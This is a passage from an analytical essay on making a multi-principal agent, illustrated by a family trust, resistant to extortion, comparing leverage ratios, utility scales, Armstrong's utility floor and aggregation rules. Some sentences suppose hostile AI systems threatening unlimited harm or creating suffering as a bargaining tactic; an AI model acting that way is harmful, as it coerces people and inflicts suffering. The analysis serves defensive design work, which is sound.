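| Value has no upper limit, and bad weighs much more | Unlikely |

With separate totals, extra good can't make up for extra bad once the good has reached its limit. If the bad has a limit of the same size, a large enough future reaches both and they cancel out. If the bad has no limit, the future is probably worse than nothing. The "uncertain" entry has less to do with threats than with trade, because people who always want more resources for their own idea of the good have less to gain from trading with one another.

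The table is about the value of the future, so it doesn't directly predict whose values an extortioner would choose to threaten. But a view that loses a lot for each unit of resources used to cause harm also has a high g, so it will rank near the top of her list. People who hold such a view can suffer even if nobody ever carries out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the correct moral view would be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

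All of this is preliminary. The two authors admit that they have "not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance", and they make their claim that specific harms give more leverage in a footnote, without a model to support it. They say there is very little public writing on threats, partly because researchers fear that spreading their work would make threats more likely.

### Is suffering cheaper to produce than happiness?

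Moorhouse and MacAskill are concerned partly because some bad things may take far fewer resources to create than any good that could compensate for them. Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) argues against expecting this in the long run. Shulman imagines civilisations that can build computers to produce as much pleasure, or as much pain, as possible from each unit of energy. By symmetry, he would expect the two yields to be equal unless shown otherwise. He thinks our own experience may mislead us. A fatal injury deprives an animal of far more offspring than one mating produces, so evolution would tend to make injury hurt more than sex pleases, but a designed mind need not copy this pattern.

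The commenter Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that stimulating nerves easily induces horrific pain. Shulman answered that this too is a fact about evolved animals. His reply is reasonable for the machines he has in mind, but it is little help to the trust today, because the barn owner is threatening to use ordinary hens.

Even if Shulman is right, suffering-averse principals may be the easiest to extort. Suppose a principal would use resources to produce pleasure and counts a unit of pain as exactly as bad as a unit of pleasure is good. If an extortioner uses one unit of resources to cause pain, this principal could offset the harm by using one unit to produce pleasure. An agent acting for this principal alone would therefore give up at most one unit to stop her, so the leverage ratio is 1. For a principal who counts pain a hundred times as heavily,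 the ratio is 100. If each principal instead has a tenth of the weight in a pool that all the principals value equally, the ratios fall to 0.1 and 10. The second principal's priorities make it a good target, whatever technology the extortioner has.

Knutsson (2017) doubts that Shulman's question has a clear meaning. He points out that nobody could say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient without knowing what a unit of each is, and pleasure and pain may have the same problem. He adds that Shulman leaves out the cost of developing the machines, and that machines for pain might be cheaper or easier to develop. His doubt about units matters for general predictions about suffering-averse principals, but less for ranking the threats against a particular one. To rank those, an assessor needs to know only how much money S would give up to prevent a certain amount of suffering, which S's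 own choices can reveal.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, an introduction to risks of suffering on a cosmic scale, mentions a different asymmetry. A utopia may need many conditions to hold together, whereas a huge increase in suffering is a relatively simple condition. The guide gives this simplicity as a possible reason why suffering is easier to prevent, but it also helps an extortioner, who has only one condition to bring about.

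She can also keep adding to the harm, because S's utility may have no lowest value, whereas a woodland can lose no more than all its trees. She may not mind the suffering at all, in which case she pays only for feed and heating.

Hedonic Treader, a reader of Shulman's post, pointed out that if powerful factions in the future want to create pleasure, rivals could extort them by threatening to cause pain. If nobody powerful cared about pain, causing it would have no practical use. Another reader wondered whether threats of extreme pain would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. They might be, because, as Slantchev points out, people who make promises have to use resources to keep them when they work, while people who make threats have to use resources to carry them out only when they fail.

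There is a less obvious limit on what suffering-averse principals should pay. In another reply to Shulman, the Center for Reducing Suffering mentions an Epicurean view that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. A principal with this view would use money only to relieve suffering, so paying an extortioner leaves other suffering unrelieved. The same is true of any combined agent that could spend its money this way. Suppose one unit spent on relief would spare S an amount r. The agent then loses at least w × r by conceding a unit, where w is S's weight, so K can't be lower than that. The leverage ratio of a threat that harms only S is w × g / K, so it can't exceed g / r.

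S's weight has dropped out. If the barn owner can cause 40 of harm per unit and the trust can relieve 40 per unit elsewhere, her leverage ratio is at most 1. In the hens' case, if S cares equally about every hen and 5 million dollars could rescue more than 200,000 equally miserable hens from existing farms, the trust does more for S by refusing to pay and rescuing those hens. The ratio of 4 in the table assumes that no such opportunities are left, because K = 1 means that a unit spent elsewhere would spare S at most 10. Suffering-averse values are therefore unusually exposed to threats only where the same money can cause much more suffering than it can relieve.

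### Shared aversion, small holdings and a single oak

The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that most moral views agree on preventing severe suffering, though they disagree about what is good. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann suggests that such overlap could make extortion less attractive, because a threat against shared values may hurt the extortioner too, and others who hold those values may retaliate. He thinks overlap with powerful agents matters more than the number of people who hold exactly the same values. But he also thinks spreading one's values makes extortioners more likely to target them.

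Once the principals have pooled their resources, the leverage ratio rises if other principals share S's aversion to suffering and falls if the extortioner shares it. Suppose that R and L dislike suffering a twentieth as much as S does. Causing it then harms each of them by 2 per unit of cost, and the ratio rises from 4 to 5.8. If the extortioner also dislikes suffering, her distress adds to her cost, and a 45 per cent increase in that cost would cancel the rise exactly.

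The trust can't rely on this, because the people who mind suffering least are the most likely to threaten it. Even if the average farmer is kind, one indifferent person with empty barns is enough to make the threat. Disliking the result doesn't always prevent it either. According to the guide, AI systems with different goals may create something bad as a tactic when they fail to reach a compromise, even if none of them wants it for its own sake, and the same could be true of people.

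Retaliation is a better defence because it works on indifferent extortionists too. If others were certain to impose a loss on the barn owner equal to the cost of her threat, her leverage ratio would halve, from 4 to 2. But they would have to find out what she had done and care enough to act, and people who merely prefer that hens not suffer may do neither.

Suffering-averse principals may also own little that an extortioner wants. Baumann suggests in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* that potential victims could deliberately accumulate resources that are of little use to an extortioner. If Bob had a PhD instead of money, and Alice's button erased it along with his memory of it, she couldn't extort him because he would have nothing to give her. Alice could still demand that Bob work for her, though, and Baumann elsewhere counts time among the resources that an extortioner might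 want. Pooling resources removes this protection. If S brings only knowledge to the trust and the other principals bring cash, an extortioner can use S's fear to demand the cash. S's protection then depends on whether the pool as a whole is hard to hand over. For example, a trust that owned only woodland it was forbidden to sell would be a poor target, whatever its principals feared.

Other values can be just as cheap to threaten. Suppose the woodland contains an ancient oak that L loves more than all the other trees. Cutting it down would cost the extortioner 0.01 units and harm L by 2. That is 200 units of harm per unit of cost, and multiplying by L's weight of 0.3 gives a leverage ratio of 60. The oak belongs at the top of the list, far above the hens. Publishing a secret can cost the extortioner even less, almost nothing.

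But there is only one oak, and the trust would concede at most 0.6 units to save it, so an extortioner who wants 5 units has to threaten something else. An assessor should therefore record both the leverage ratio of each act and its highest concession ceiling. Threats to irreplaceable objects may have very high ratios and low ceilings, while threats to cause suffering can have a lower ratio and a much higher ceiling.

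The oak is also easier to protect, since the trust can't put a fence around every place where somebody might cause suffering. A fence and a night watchman might raise the cost of reaching the oak to 0.5 units, which would bring the ratio down to 1.2. Pooling helps because L alone might not have been able to afford the watchman. But L's love of the oak can still be the best target for an extortioner who makes small demands.

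### Hiding what a principal fears

The barn owner wouldn't have written about hens if she hadn't known about the minority. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann lists hiding or misrepresenting one's values as a possible defence, because an extortioner then can't find the most effective threat. He writes that this would lower both r2 and t, but by his own definition r2 should rise, which is what the victim wants. If Alice knew so little about Bob that her best threat would cost him only 2,000 dollars, r2 would rise from 0.11 to 1, and t would fall from 20 to 4 if her own cost stayed at 500 dollars.

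In the three-principal example, perfect concealment of S would leave the smear campaign as the best threat in the table and reduce the leverage ratio from 4 to 1.2. Imperfect concealment may achieve nothing. Suppose the extortioner demands almost the whole ceiling and always carries out a threat that fails. For each unit she would lose by carrying out the threat, threatening suffering gains her 4 if the trust includes S and loses her 1 if it doesn't. The smear campaign gains her 1.2 either way, so she will switch to it only if she thinks the chance that the trust includes S is below 44 per cent. A single large donation to an animal charity could reveal that S is included.

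Hiding which principal has the fear isn't enough either. Without knowing that a minority exists or what its weight is, the barn owner can still make an effective threat if she knows how much the trust as a whole would give up to keep the barns empty. She can find that out by making a small threat and seeing whether the trust gives in.

A trading partner needs the same figure. A farmer who would close her farm for a price won't approach the trust unless she thinks it might pay. The trade that Moorhouse and MacAskill hope for depends on people knowing what others care about. If S's values are secret, the trust can still look for farms to buy, perhaps through an intermediary, but it will miss sellers it doesn't know about and may reveal itself through its purchases. Losing trade can also make the trust more vulnerable to extortion. Baumann notes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that being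 generally cooperative discourages extortion, because a threat puts future trade at risk. An outsider who doesn't expect to trade with the trust has no future trade to lose by threatening it.

Secrecy also makes the agent harder to trust. Partners who discover that it lied about its aims will have reason to doubt its other statements, including any promise to refuse threats. The principals also need to check that the agent gives them their agreed weights. If it shows outsiders no sign of caring about suffering, S may have trouble telling whether it is hiding its concern or neglecting S's values. Private reports to S would help, but each one could leak.

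S has another reason to be wary of concealment. An extortioner who can't tell which agents fear suffering may threaten several, including some that don't. Those agents will refuse, and if she then carries out her threats, the suffering is as bad for S as if she had carried out a threat against the trust.

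## Set a common scale and decide whether to bound it

A designer has to put the utilities on a common scale before choosing weights, because the weights mean nothing without one. Threats make the scale harder to set, since an enemy can produce outcomes far worse than anything S would otherwise face, and the designer has to decide whether those outcomes should count in setting it.

### One threat on three scales

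Suppose S's ordinary outcomes run from 0 to 100, and the worst outcome an enemy could create for it is −9,900. A's outcomes run from 0 to 100 whether or not it has enemies. The weights are again 0.1 for S and 0.9 for A, and the pool holds 100 units, each worth 1 to each principal before any scaling. S starts at 100. If the agent refuses, an extortioner is certain to bring about S's worst outcome, a harm of 10,000.

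The designer could divide each principal's utilities by the range of its ordinary outcomes. That range is 100 for both principals, so the relative sizes of their utilities stay the same. The concession ceiling is then 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 units, and the agent would hand over the whole pool.

She could instead divide by the full range, including outcomes caused by enemies. That range is 10,000 for S and still 100 for A. The harm then counts as 1, and a unit of the pool counts as 0.0001 for S and 0.01 for A. The ceiling is 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.0001 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 11 units.

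Or she could keep the ordinary scale and ignore any loss that takes S below −100. S can then lose at most 200, and the ceiling is 20 units.

| Scale | Threatened harm, after scaling | S's ordinary range, after scaling | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary outcomes, no floor | 100 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Full range | 1 | 0.01 | about 11 |
| Ordinary outcomes, floor at −100 | 2 | 1 | 20 |

The full range gives the lowest ceiling, but it also cuts S's influence on every other decision by 99 per cent because of an outcome that may never happen. For example, a policy might raise S's utility by 50 and lower A's by 1. On the ordinary scale the agent adopts it, because 0.1 × 0.5 is more than 0.9 × 0.01. On the full-range scale S's weighted gain shrinks to 0.1 × 0.005, so the agent rejects the policy.

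Giving S more weight to make up for this would bring back the ceiling of 1,000, because rescaling multiplies all of S's utilities by the same number and so has the same effect as changing S's weight. To lower the ceiling to 20 by rescaling alone, the designer would have to cut S's share of the total weight from 10 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The floor also lowers the ceiling to 20, but it leaves S its 10 per cent in ordinary decisions because it changes only the utilities that would fall below it.

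The full-range scale also works only because A can't be hurt as badly as S can. If an enemy could bring A down to −9,900 too, both ranges would be 10,000, and the ceiling for a threat against S would be 1,000 again.

### Range, variance and equal say

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) is the fullest study of such scales. It is mostly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but the mathematics is the same, with her credence in each theory replacing the weight on each principal. Each method in the paper makes one statistical property equal for every theory. Scaling by range equalises the distance in value between the best and worst options. Scaling by variance equalises how widely the options' values spread around their average.

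Their test is whether theories with equal credence have equal influence on decisions. Suppose someone is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism and gives the rest of her credence to a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If a life has the same value on both theories, she should almost never lie, even to save billions of people. S affects the agent in much the same way when the scale is ordinary and there is no floor.

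Scaling by range fails in the opposite direction. In another of their examples, Sophie has 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a utilitarianism whose value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. With equal ranges, one lie is as bad on the first theory as the ten billion lives of agony are on the second, so she must tell the truth, and she would have to even if her credence in the ban were 0.000001 per cent. The utilitarian theory loses its influence over everyday choices because its range includes a few extreme outcomes. S loses to A on the full-range scale for the same reason.

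MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance for two reasons. First, a theory that rates all options equally has no influence on a decision, so we can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. If distance means ordinary straight-line distance, it is proportional to the standard deviation, and equal influence requires equal variance. (If it means the largest single difference, the same argument supports range.) The second argument comes from the study of voting and concerns the gain, by a theory's own standards, from a tiny rise in the person's credence in it. Variance is the only scale on which that gain is the same for every theory.

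Neither argument concerns threats. The agent's options don't include the enemy's act, but they do include refusing a demand, which can lead to −9,900, so S's variance depends on how common such options are. Suppose that, for each principal, half of the ordinary options are worth 0 and half are worth 100, and a small share of S's options lead to its worst outcome.

| Share of S's options that lead to −9,900 | S's ordinary influence relative to A's | Ceiling |
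| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | falls by 2 per cent | about 983 |
| 1 in 10,000 | falls to less than half | about 475 |
| 1 in 100 | falls to a twentieth | about 56 |

With variance scaling, the ceiling depends largely on the designer's guess about how often the agent will meet extortioners. MacAskill and colleagues would base the shares on the decision-maker's probabilities before she sees any evidence, so that the scale doesn't shift as she learns. If the family trust's trustee used his current beliefs instead, every threatening letter would make very bad options look more common and so shrink S's influence. The trust would become harder to extort, but outsiders could reduce the minority's say in everything else by sending threats.

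MacAskill and colleagues also reject what they call narrow methods, which set a new scale for each decision. A narrow range scale protects the agent if the only options are to pay 5 units or refuse. Each principal's preference between the two then counts as 1, A's 0.9 outweighs S's 0.1, and the agent refuses however terrible the threat. But it would also refuse to spend 5 units on preventing an equally terrible accident. And the extortioner can get around the scale by adding an absurd option to her letter, such as a gift of all 100 units. A's range is then 100 units, so a payment of 5 is only 0.05 of that range, and the agent pays. The extortioner could get up to 11 units this way. MacAskill and colleagues make the more general objection that any narrow method can lead an agent in a circle, choosing one option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first.

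### Leaving enemies out of the scale

Stuart Armstrong worked on the same problem with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* he suspects that a range scale opens an agent up to extortion because it counts the worst possible outcome. In the example the scale protects the agent instead, because S's terrible worst case shrinks S. His suspicion is correct when A has an equally terrible worst case. He still found that range had the best formal properties of the methods he compared. A range scale doesn't change when somebody adds a copy of an existing option, or when the agent distinguishes two situations by an irrelevant detail such as the colour of the ink in a proposal, whereas a variance scale changes in both cases.

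Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* later described the range as the amount a principal would pay to stop a nemesis from taking over all the decisions, and added that principals would have an incentive to lie about it. S's best lie would be to deny its fear by reporting 0 as its worst outcome. Its ordinary preferences would then regain their full influence, and the ceiling would be 10. The agent would also ignore anything that happened to S below 0, so S would in effect have chosen its own floor.

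In the first post, Armstrong was most drawn to a scale that runs from the result of a random policy to the result of the best one. If only one option in 10,000 leads to S's worst outcome, that outcome barely affects the scale, and the ceiling stays at about 980. One commenter suggested making a dollar worth the same to every principal, but accepted that this could give absurd results for principals who don't care about dollars. In this example, the suggestion gives the ordinary scale again, with a ceiling of 1,000.

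In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong replaced the random policy with a *random dictator*, a policy that picks one principal at random and does whatever that principal likes best. No principal would choose −9,900 for S, so malicious outcomes no longer affect the scale. Suppose that A's favourite policy leaves S at 0, that S's leaves A at 0, and that the lottery picks each principal in proportion to its weight. A then expects 90, which is 10 short of its best, while S expects 10, which is 90 short. Dividing each principal's utilities by its shortfall multiplies A's advantage over S by nine, from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1. Armstrong notes that this counts the weights twice and has no clean remedy for it. The new scale lowers the ceiling to about 122 units, which is still more than the pool. Malicious outcomes no longer reduce S's ordinary influence, but S's utility can still fall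 to −9,900.

### Armstrong's cut-off

Armstrong's *Change utility, reduce extortion* proposes a limit on how far utility can fall. He imagines a friendly AI that maximises an unbounded utility and a hostile AI that threatens it with unlimited harm. His remedy, which he calls a crude hack, is to find a level that utility would never reach "naturally and realistically". Only an AI deliberately working to lower utility should be able to push it below this level, not one that is merely incompetent or indifferent. It must also be extremely unlikely that utility falls that far by chance, or that an AI appears whose goal is to minimise it. The friendly AI then treats everything below the level as no worse than the level itself. It still has a reason to climb back above the level, but an extortioner gains nothing by threatening to go lower.

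S has some reason to welcome the floor. Without it, an extortioner who wants the whole pool has to threaten S with a harm of at least 1,000, and she may carry out the threat if something goes wrong. With the floor at −100, she can get at most 20 units, and she only needs to threaten a harm of 200 to get them.

Armstrong expects some readers to dislike an agent that is indifferent among terrible outcomes, so he offers a second version that still ranks them correctly. He predicts that an extortioner would then aim exactly at the cut-off. He admits that the new function behaves oddly there, though the AI should almost never reach that point by accident. A simpler function that also keeps the order could count all of S's losses below −100 as at most another 10, approaching 10 as things get worse. The ceiling would stay below 21. In both of Armstrong's versions the extortioner still targets something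 S cares about, whereas the surrogate goals in Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* are meant to draw her towards something meaningless.

His test for where to set the floor suits the AIs he imagines better than it suits the trust. The barn owner threatens, out of malice, the same harm that egg farmers cause for profit. A floor that only malice could reach would therefore have to lie below anything she can do with 200,000 hens, and it would not weaken her threat. To protect the trust against her, the floor has to be higher, among harms that also happen by accident or through indifference.

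A designer can instead start from the largest concession she is prepared to risk. When each unit of the pool is worth 1 to every principal, the largest possible concession is S's weight multiplied by the distance from S's starting point to the floor. The less weight a principal has, the lower its floor can be. With a limit of 20 units, the floor can be 200 below S's starting point if S's weight is 0.1, and 2,000 below if it is 0.01.

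### What the floor costs S

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an accident, with no extortioner involved, will take S to −9,900. The agent would spend up to 10 units to remove the risk if there were no floor, but at most 0.2 with the floor at −100.

The agent also makes bad choices between risks. Given a choice between a 10 per cent chance of −9,900 and a 10.1 per cent chance of −100, it takes the first, because it treats the two losses as equal and the first is slightly less likely. A is indifferent between them, but S, by its own utility, expects to lose 1,000 instead of about 20. The version that counts deeper losses as up to 10 worse chooses correctly here, but it would make the same mistake if the chance of the smaller loss were 11 per cent.

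Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, proves a related result about agents that value total well-being but limit how much it can count. Such agents sometimes choose prospects that are better for nobody and worse for somebody. Both this and the choice of the larger disaster above violate the Pareto condition behind Harsanyi's theorem. The agent may still respect S's utility as altered by the floor, but the altered utility does not represent S's preferences.

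A floor also might not match anybody's values. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, doubt that badness has a lower limit, since further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. They also point out that with any such limit, the importance of an act can depend on distant events that it doesn't affect. If S counts suffering everywhere, and farms on another continent have already brought S down to −95, the agent would pay the barn owner at most half a unit, and would spend no more than that to rescue S from a local disaster. Measuring the floor from S's present position would avoid this, but the floor would then drop after each new harm.

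These losses fall on S, which had the most to gain from protection against extreme harm. A loses little and gets a safer pool.

### Working around the floor

A floor doesn't prevent extortion by threats that don't go below it. If the extortioner loses 5 units by causing a harm of 200, her leverage ratio is still 4, and she can still demand up to 20 units. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, S ends up at the floor. Nobody can then extort the agent by threatening S with anything worse, but the agent also has no reason to protect S from it.

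The floor has to apply to the total of S's losses. If it limits only the loss from each separate harm, the extortioner can threaten five barns instead of one. Each is worth 20 units to the agent, so the five together are worth the whole pool. With a floor on the total, rival extortioners weaken each other's threats, because an agent that expects one of them to push S to the floor anyway gains nothing by paying another. But S is unprotected once somebody has used up the limit. If the limit resets every January, an extortioner can collect 20 units a year and empty the pool in five years.

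Floors for several principals also add up. An animal disease might leave every principal 200 worse off. The combined agent would then give up as much as 200 units to prevent it, twice what it has, even though each floor looks safe on its own.

A commenter on *Change utility, reduce extortion* objected that a floor solves only half of the problem. If utility has no upper limit, a hostile AI can threaten to cap it, and losing unlimited gains may be as bad as suffering unlimited harm. The commenter also suggested an upper limit. Armstrong replied that "we would like an infinite carrot", and that cutting utility off at the top would almost guarantee never getting more. That is a good reason not to add the upper limit, but it doesn't answer the objection. The commenter added that an extortioner could let the agent's utility grow very high and then threaten to take the gains away. For example,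 if the trust does so well that S rises from 100 to 1,000 while the floor stays at −100, the ceiling is 110 units, more than the original pool.

The commenter thought the agent might limit its own growth to avoid such a threat. Another comment described this as preferable to altering the agent's values. The agent would not grow past the dangerous point until it was sure nobody could undo the gains. That might work for an AI that expects to become secure eventually, but a trust may never become secure. Raising the floor as S prospers would keep the ceiling at 20, but the agent would then treat a loss of 200 as no better than losing everything S had gained.

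### No floor at all

Bounding everybody except S can't work, however little weight S has, because a weighted sum is unbounded if any one of its members is. Beckstead and Thomas explain this and show more generally that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three defects. It may be *reckless*, giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. It may be *timid*, refusing to accept a slight increase in risk however large the gain. Or it may rank one option above a second and the second above a third without ranking the first above the third. They think bad outcomes raise the same problem, because an agent is timid about them if its scale has a floor and reckless if it doesn't.

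Extortioners can exploit this recklessness. In the puzzle known as Pascal's Mugging, which Kosonen discusses, a stranger promises a thousand quadrillion happy days for a little money, and somebody with unbounded utility ought to pay. Threats work the same way. If the agent gives a threat one chance in a million of being real, an extortioner can demand all 100 units by threatening S with a harm of a billion. Cutting S's weight to 0.01 only means that the extortioner has to threaten ten billion. She fails only if the probability the agent gives her threat falls at least as fast as the threatened harm grows. An agent could also ignore all probabilities below some threshold, a policy that takes up most of Kosonen's thesis. This would stop the mugger, but not the barn owner, whose threat is quite likely to be real. It also leaves the agent open to *money pumps*, series of choices that end in a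 certain loss.

Lexical priority is the extreme case, as when some people believe that extreme suffering is worse than any amount of lesser evils. *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding, 2020) defends such views against the objection that the priority must begin abruptly, for instance when a hot object reaches a certain temperature.

If S holds a view of this kind, an agent that respects it can't weaken the threat by cutting S's weight, because A cares only about the pool. The agent would hand over the whole pool whether S's weight was 0.0001 or 0.9. It would hesitate only if the same money could prevent more extreme suffering elsewhere. Rescaling doesn't help either, because a range scale would have to shrink S's ordinary preferences to nothing, and the other scales leave the priority unchanged.

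For weights to matter again, the designer has to replace the priority with a finite exchange rate. She might rule that one episode of extreme suffering is as bad for S as losing 10,000 units of the pool. At a weight of 0.1, the agent would then give up at most 1,000 units to prevent an episode, and a floor could lower that limit further. But it wouldn't give up one unit to remove a risk of less than one in a thousand. If the pool grew large enough, the agent would allow an episode to keep 1,001 units. S believes no such rate exists, so it may well refuse to join on these terms. Its alternative is an agent that hands everything to the first convincing extortioner and then has nothing left to spend on preventing extreme suffering.

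## Choose the rule that combines the principals

If S won't join an agent that adds utilities, the designer can offer another way of combining them. Suppose A and S keep their weights of 0.9 and 0.1, both have a utility of 100, and every unit the agent concedes lowers each utility by 1. If the agent refuses, an extortioner is certain to reduce S's utility to 1 and leave A's unchanged. The concession ceiling can be anything from 0 to 99 units, depending on the rule.

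### One threat under six rules

| Rule | Arithmetic at a weight of 0.1 | Ceiling if S's weight is 0.1 | Ceiling if S's weight is 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 0.1 × 99 | 9.9 | about 1 |
| Weighted product | 100 − 100^0.9 × 1^0.1 | about 36.9 | about 4.5 |
| Protect the worst-off | 100 − 1 | 99 | 99 |
| S may veto a refusal | 100 − 1 | 99 | 99 |
| Weighted majority vote | A outvotes S | 0 | 0 |
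| Separate budgets | all that S owns | 10 | 1 |

Under the weighted product, the agent raises each principal's utility to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. If the agent pays D units, each principal's utility is 100 − D, and so is the product. If it refuses, the product is 100^0.9 × 1^0.1, or about 63.1. The agent therefore prefers to pay any demand below about 36.9 units.

An agent that protects the worst-off principal compares outcomes by their lowest utility. Refusing leaves S with a utility of 1, so the agent would pay up to 99 to keep both principals above that. Giving S a veto over refusals sets the same limit, because S would pay up to 99 if the money were its own. If the principals vote, the agent refuses, because A has 90 per cent of the votes and gains nothing from paying. If they have separate budgets, with 10 units for S and 90 for A, S hands over all 10 of its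 units.

When S has a veto or the agent protects the worst-off, the principal most willing to concede decides what the agent does, so the weights don't affect the ceiling. When the principals value money equally, the weighted sum sets the ceiling at the average of their individual ceilings, a majority vote sets it at their weighted median, and giving everyone a veto over refusals sets it at the highest of them.

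In the family trust, where R has a weight of 0.6, L 0.3 and S 0.1, the threat of causing suffering has a leverage ratio of 4 under the weighted sum. If any principal could veto a refusal, the ratio would be 40. Under majority vote R decides alone, and the extortioner's best threat is the animal disease that also damages the family's reputation. That threat has a ratio of 3, so voting makes R the weakest link instead of S.

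Another drawback of protecting the worst-off is that it helps only whoever is lowest. If S has fallen to 1, the agent would pay nothing to stop somebody from taking A from 100 to 2, because S would still be worst-off and any payment would push S lower. The rule can also leave S with no protection against a second letter. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann describes "threat auctions", in which several extortioners threaten the same target and outbid one another. He doubts that these work well, since paying becomes less attractive when there are many threats to buy off. But an agent that has paid 99 units to the first extortioner has only one left for the next.

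### How far the product can be pushed

For small harms, the weighted product behaves much like the weighted sum. It differs when a threat brings S close to zero.

| S would fall from 100 to | Ceiling under the weighted sum | Ceiling under the weighted product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 1 | about 1 |
| 50 | 5 | about 6.7 |
| 1 | 9.9 | about 36.9 |
| 0.01 | about 10 | about 60.2 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 |

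If S's payoff falls to zero, the whole product is zero, so the agent would give up the entire pool to prevent that, even if S's weight were one in a million. Zero here is the *disagreement point*, what each principal would get if they had never reached an agreement. An extortioner who can push any one principal down to that point can therefore extort the agent, however small that principal's weight.

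The ceiling therefore depends heavily on the disagreement point. If S would have stood at −100 without the agreement, and A at 0, the ceiling for the same threat falls from 36.9 to about 7 units. S would still be far better off than without the agreement, so its loss would count for less in the product.

In return, the designer no longer has to worry about units, because multiplying all of S's utilities, including its disagreement point, by a thousand doesn't change any choice the agent makes. The trust's two advisers, who wrote down the hens as −1 and −1,000, would get the same decision from the product. But they would have to agree on S's disagreement point, which may be just as hard.

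Doubt about the threat also has a larger effect when the agent multiplies the principals' expected utilities. With a one-half chance of punishment, S expects 50.5 if the agent refuses, and the ceiling falls to about 6.6 units, less than a fifth of what it was when punishment was certain. Under the weighted sum, the ceiling would only halve. But an agent that multiplies expected utilities breaks the axioms of expected utility theory, because its value for a gamble isn't the average of its values for the outcomes.

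A designer who likes the product for its fairness can avoid some of the danger by using it only once, to set fixed weights. Near any given outcome, maximising the product is the same as maximising a weighted sum in which each principal's weight is divided by that principal's distance from the disagreement point. Both distances are 100 before the letter arrives, so the relative weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If the agent keeps those weights, the extortioner can get at most 9.9 units. The extortioner can get 36.9 only if the agent recalculates the product for every letter.

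### Vetoes and unanimity

In *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, Csaszar and Eklund (2026) work out how an organisation behaves when all its members must approve a project. They assume that people judge projects with some random error, so each member's probability of approving rises with the project's utility to that member. If two members err independently and each would approve half the time, both approve only a quarter of the time. Csaszar and Eklund then ask what utility function would make a single person approve at the same rate.

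With two members, that function is close to the lowest of three numbers: each member's utility and the sum of the two. The organisation therefore behaves roughly like its more pessimistic member, except when both members dislike a project. The sum is then the lowest number, so the organisation is more pessimistic than either member. If one member's approval is enough, the organisation instead follows the highest of the three numbers.

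In one of Csaszar and Eklund's examples, two members consider a bet that either wins or loses 10. If the organisation needs unanimity, it accepts only when the chance of winning is at least 73 per cent, but if it needs a single approval, it accepts at 11 per cent. Adding members makes an organisation more cautious under the unanimity rule and bolder under the single-approval rule. These are mathematical results about simple cases. Csaszar and Eklund leave majority voting, weighted votes and special vetoes to later work, and suggest testing the theory on real groups in a laboratory.

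Whether an organisation that requires unanimity gives in to extortion depends on which choice needs everybody's approval. If A and S must both agree to refuse, S blocks the refusal and the ceiling is 99. If they must both agree to pay, A blocks the payment and the ceiling is 0. Letting either of them authorise a payment has the same effect as giving S a veto over refusals. So a rule that all principals must agree is incomplete until the designer specifies what the agent does when they disagree. If the agent does nothing by default, the extortioner gets nothing, unless she can arrange to hold the money already, so that the agent has to act to get it back.

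Requiring unanimity for payments is a strong defence, but it makes the agent slow to do anything on which its principals disagree. Csaszar and Eklund imagine an academic department in which one faction wants theoreticians and the other wants empiricists. In their figures, even the most acceptable candidate is approved only about one time in five. S might have similar trouble getting A to approve accident prevention, even when it is cheap.

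### What a majority vote leaves undefended

Majority vote protects A's money but not S. The extortioner may still carry out her threat, either because she doesn't know the rule or because she wants to impress other targets, and S then falls to 1. A would also vote against spending even one unit to save S from a fire that did the same damage. If S had 51 per cent of the votes, the ceiling would jump to 99, because voting gives a principal's fear either no weight or full weight.

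*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* raises a more general worry, that a majority in control of a powerful AI might run no risk in oppressing the minority. In ordinary politics, nobody can oppress 49 per cent of the population without harm or risk to themselves, and a narrow majority that barely cares about doing so won't risk a civil war. The post suggests making the majority less certain of victory, for example by having delegates negotiate. The family trust is closer to ordinary politics, since an angry minority can go to court.

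The principals can also trade votes. Suppose S's influence over all the agent's other decisions is worth 10 units to A. S could offer to vote as A wishes on everything else if A agrees to pay the extortioner. A would accept for any demand below 10 units, so the ceiling rises from 0 to 10, which is what the extortioner could get from S if the budgets were separate. To keep the ceiling at 0, a designer has to forbid such deals, but the principals may want them for better reasons, such as letting S prevent accidents.

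### Separate budgets and splitting up

Separate budgets prevent the extortioner from getting any of A's 90 units, while S can still spend its own 10 as it likes. But the principals lose some of the gains from cooperation. Suppose a policy would leave A 15 units worse off and raise S's utility by 500. An agent that maximises the weighted sum would adopt it, since 0.1 × 500 is much more than 0.9 × 15. With separate budgets, S would have to compensate A, and it has only 10 units. Trade between the budgets recovers only the smaller gains.

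S could go further and divide itself, which Baumann noted may deter extortion if the parts coordinate. To see how much coordination matters, suppose the extortioner loses 5 units by carrying out her threat against S, and S can retaliate by making her lose another 10. If S divides into ten equal parts, suppose she loses only 0.5 units by carrying out a threat against one part, and can gain only 1 unit from making it. The last column gives Baumann's r1, which is what she can gain divided by what she can lose.

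| Arrangement | She can gain | She can lose | r1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S stays whole | 10 | 15 | 0.67 |
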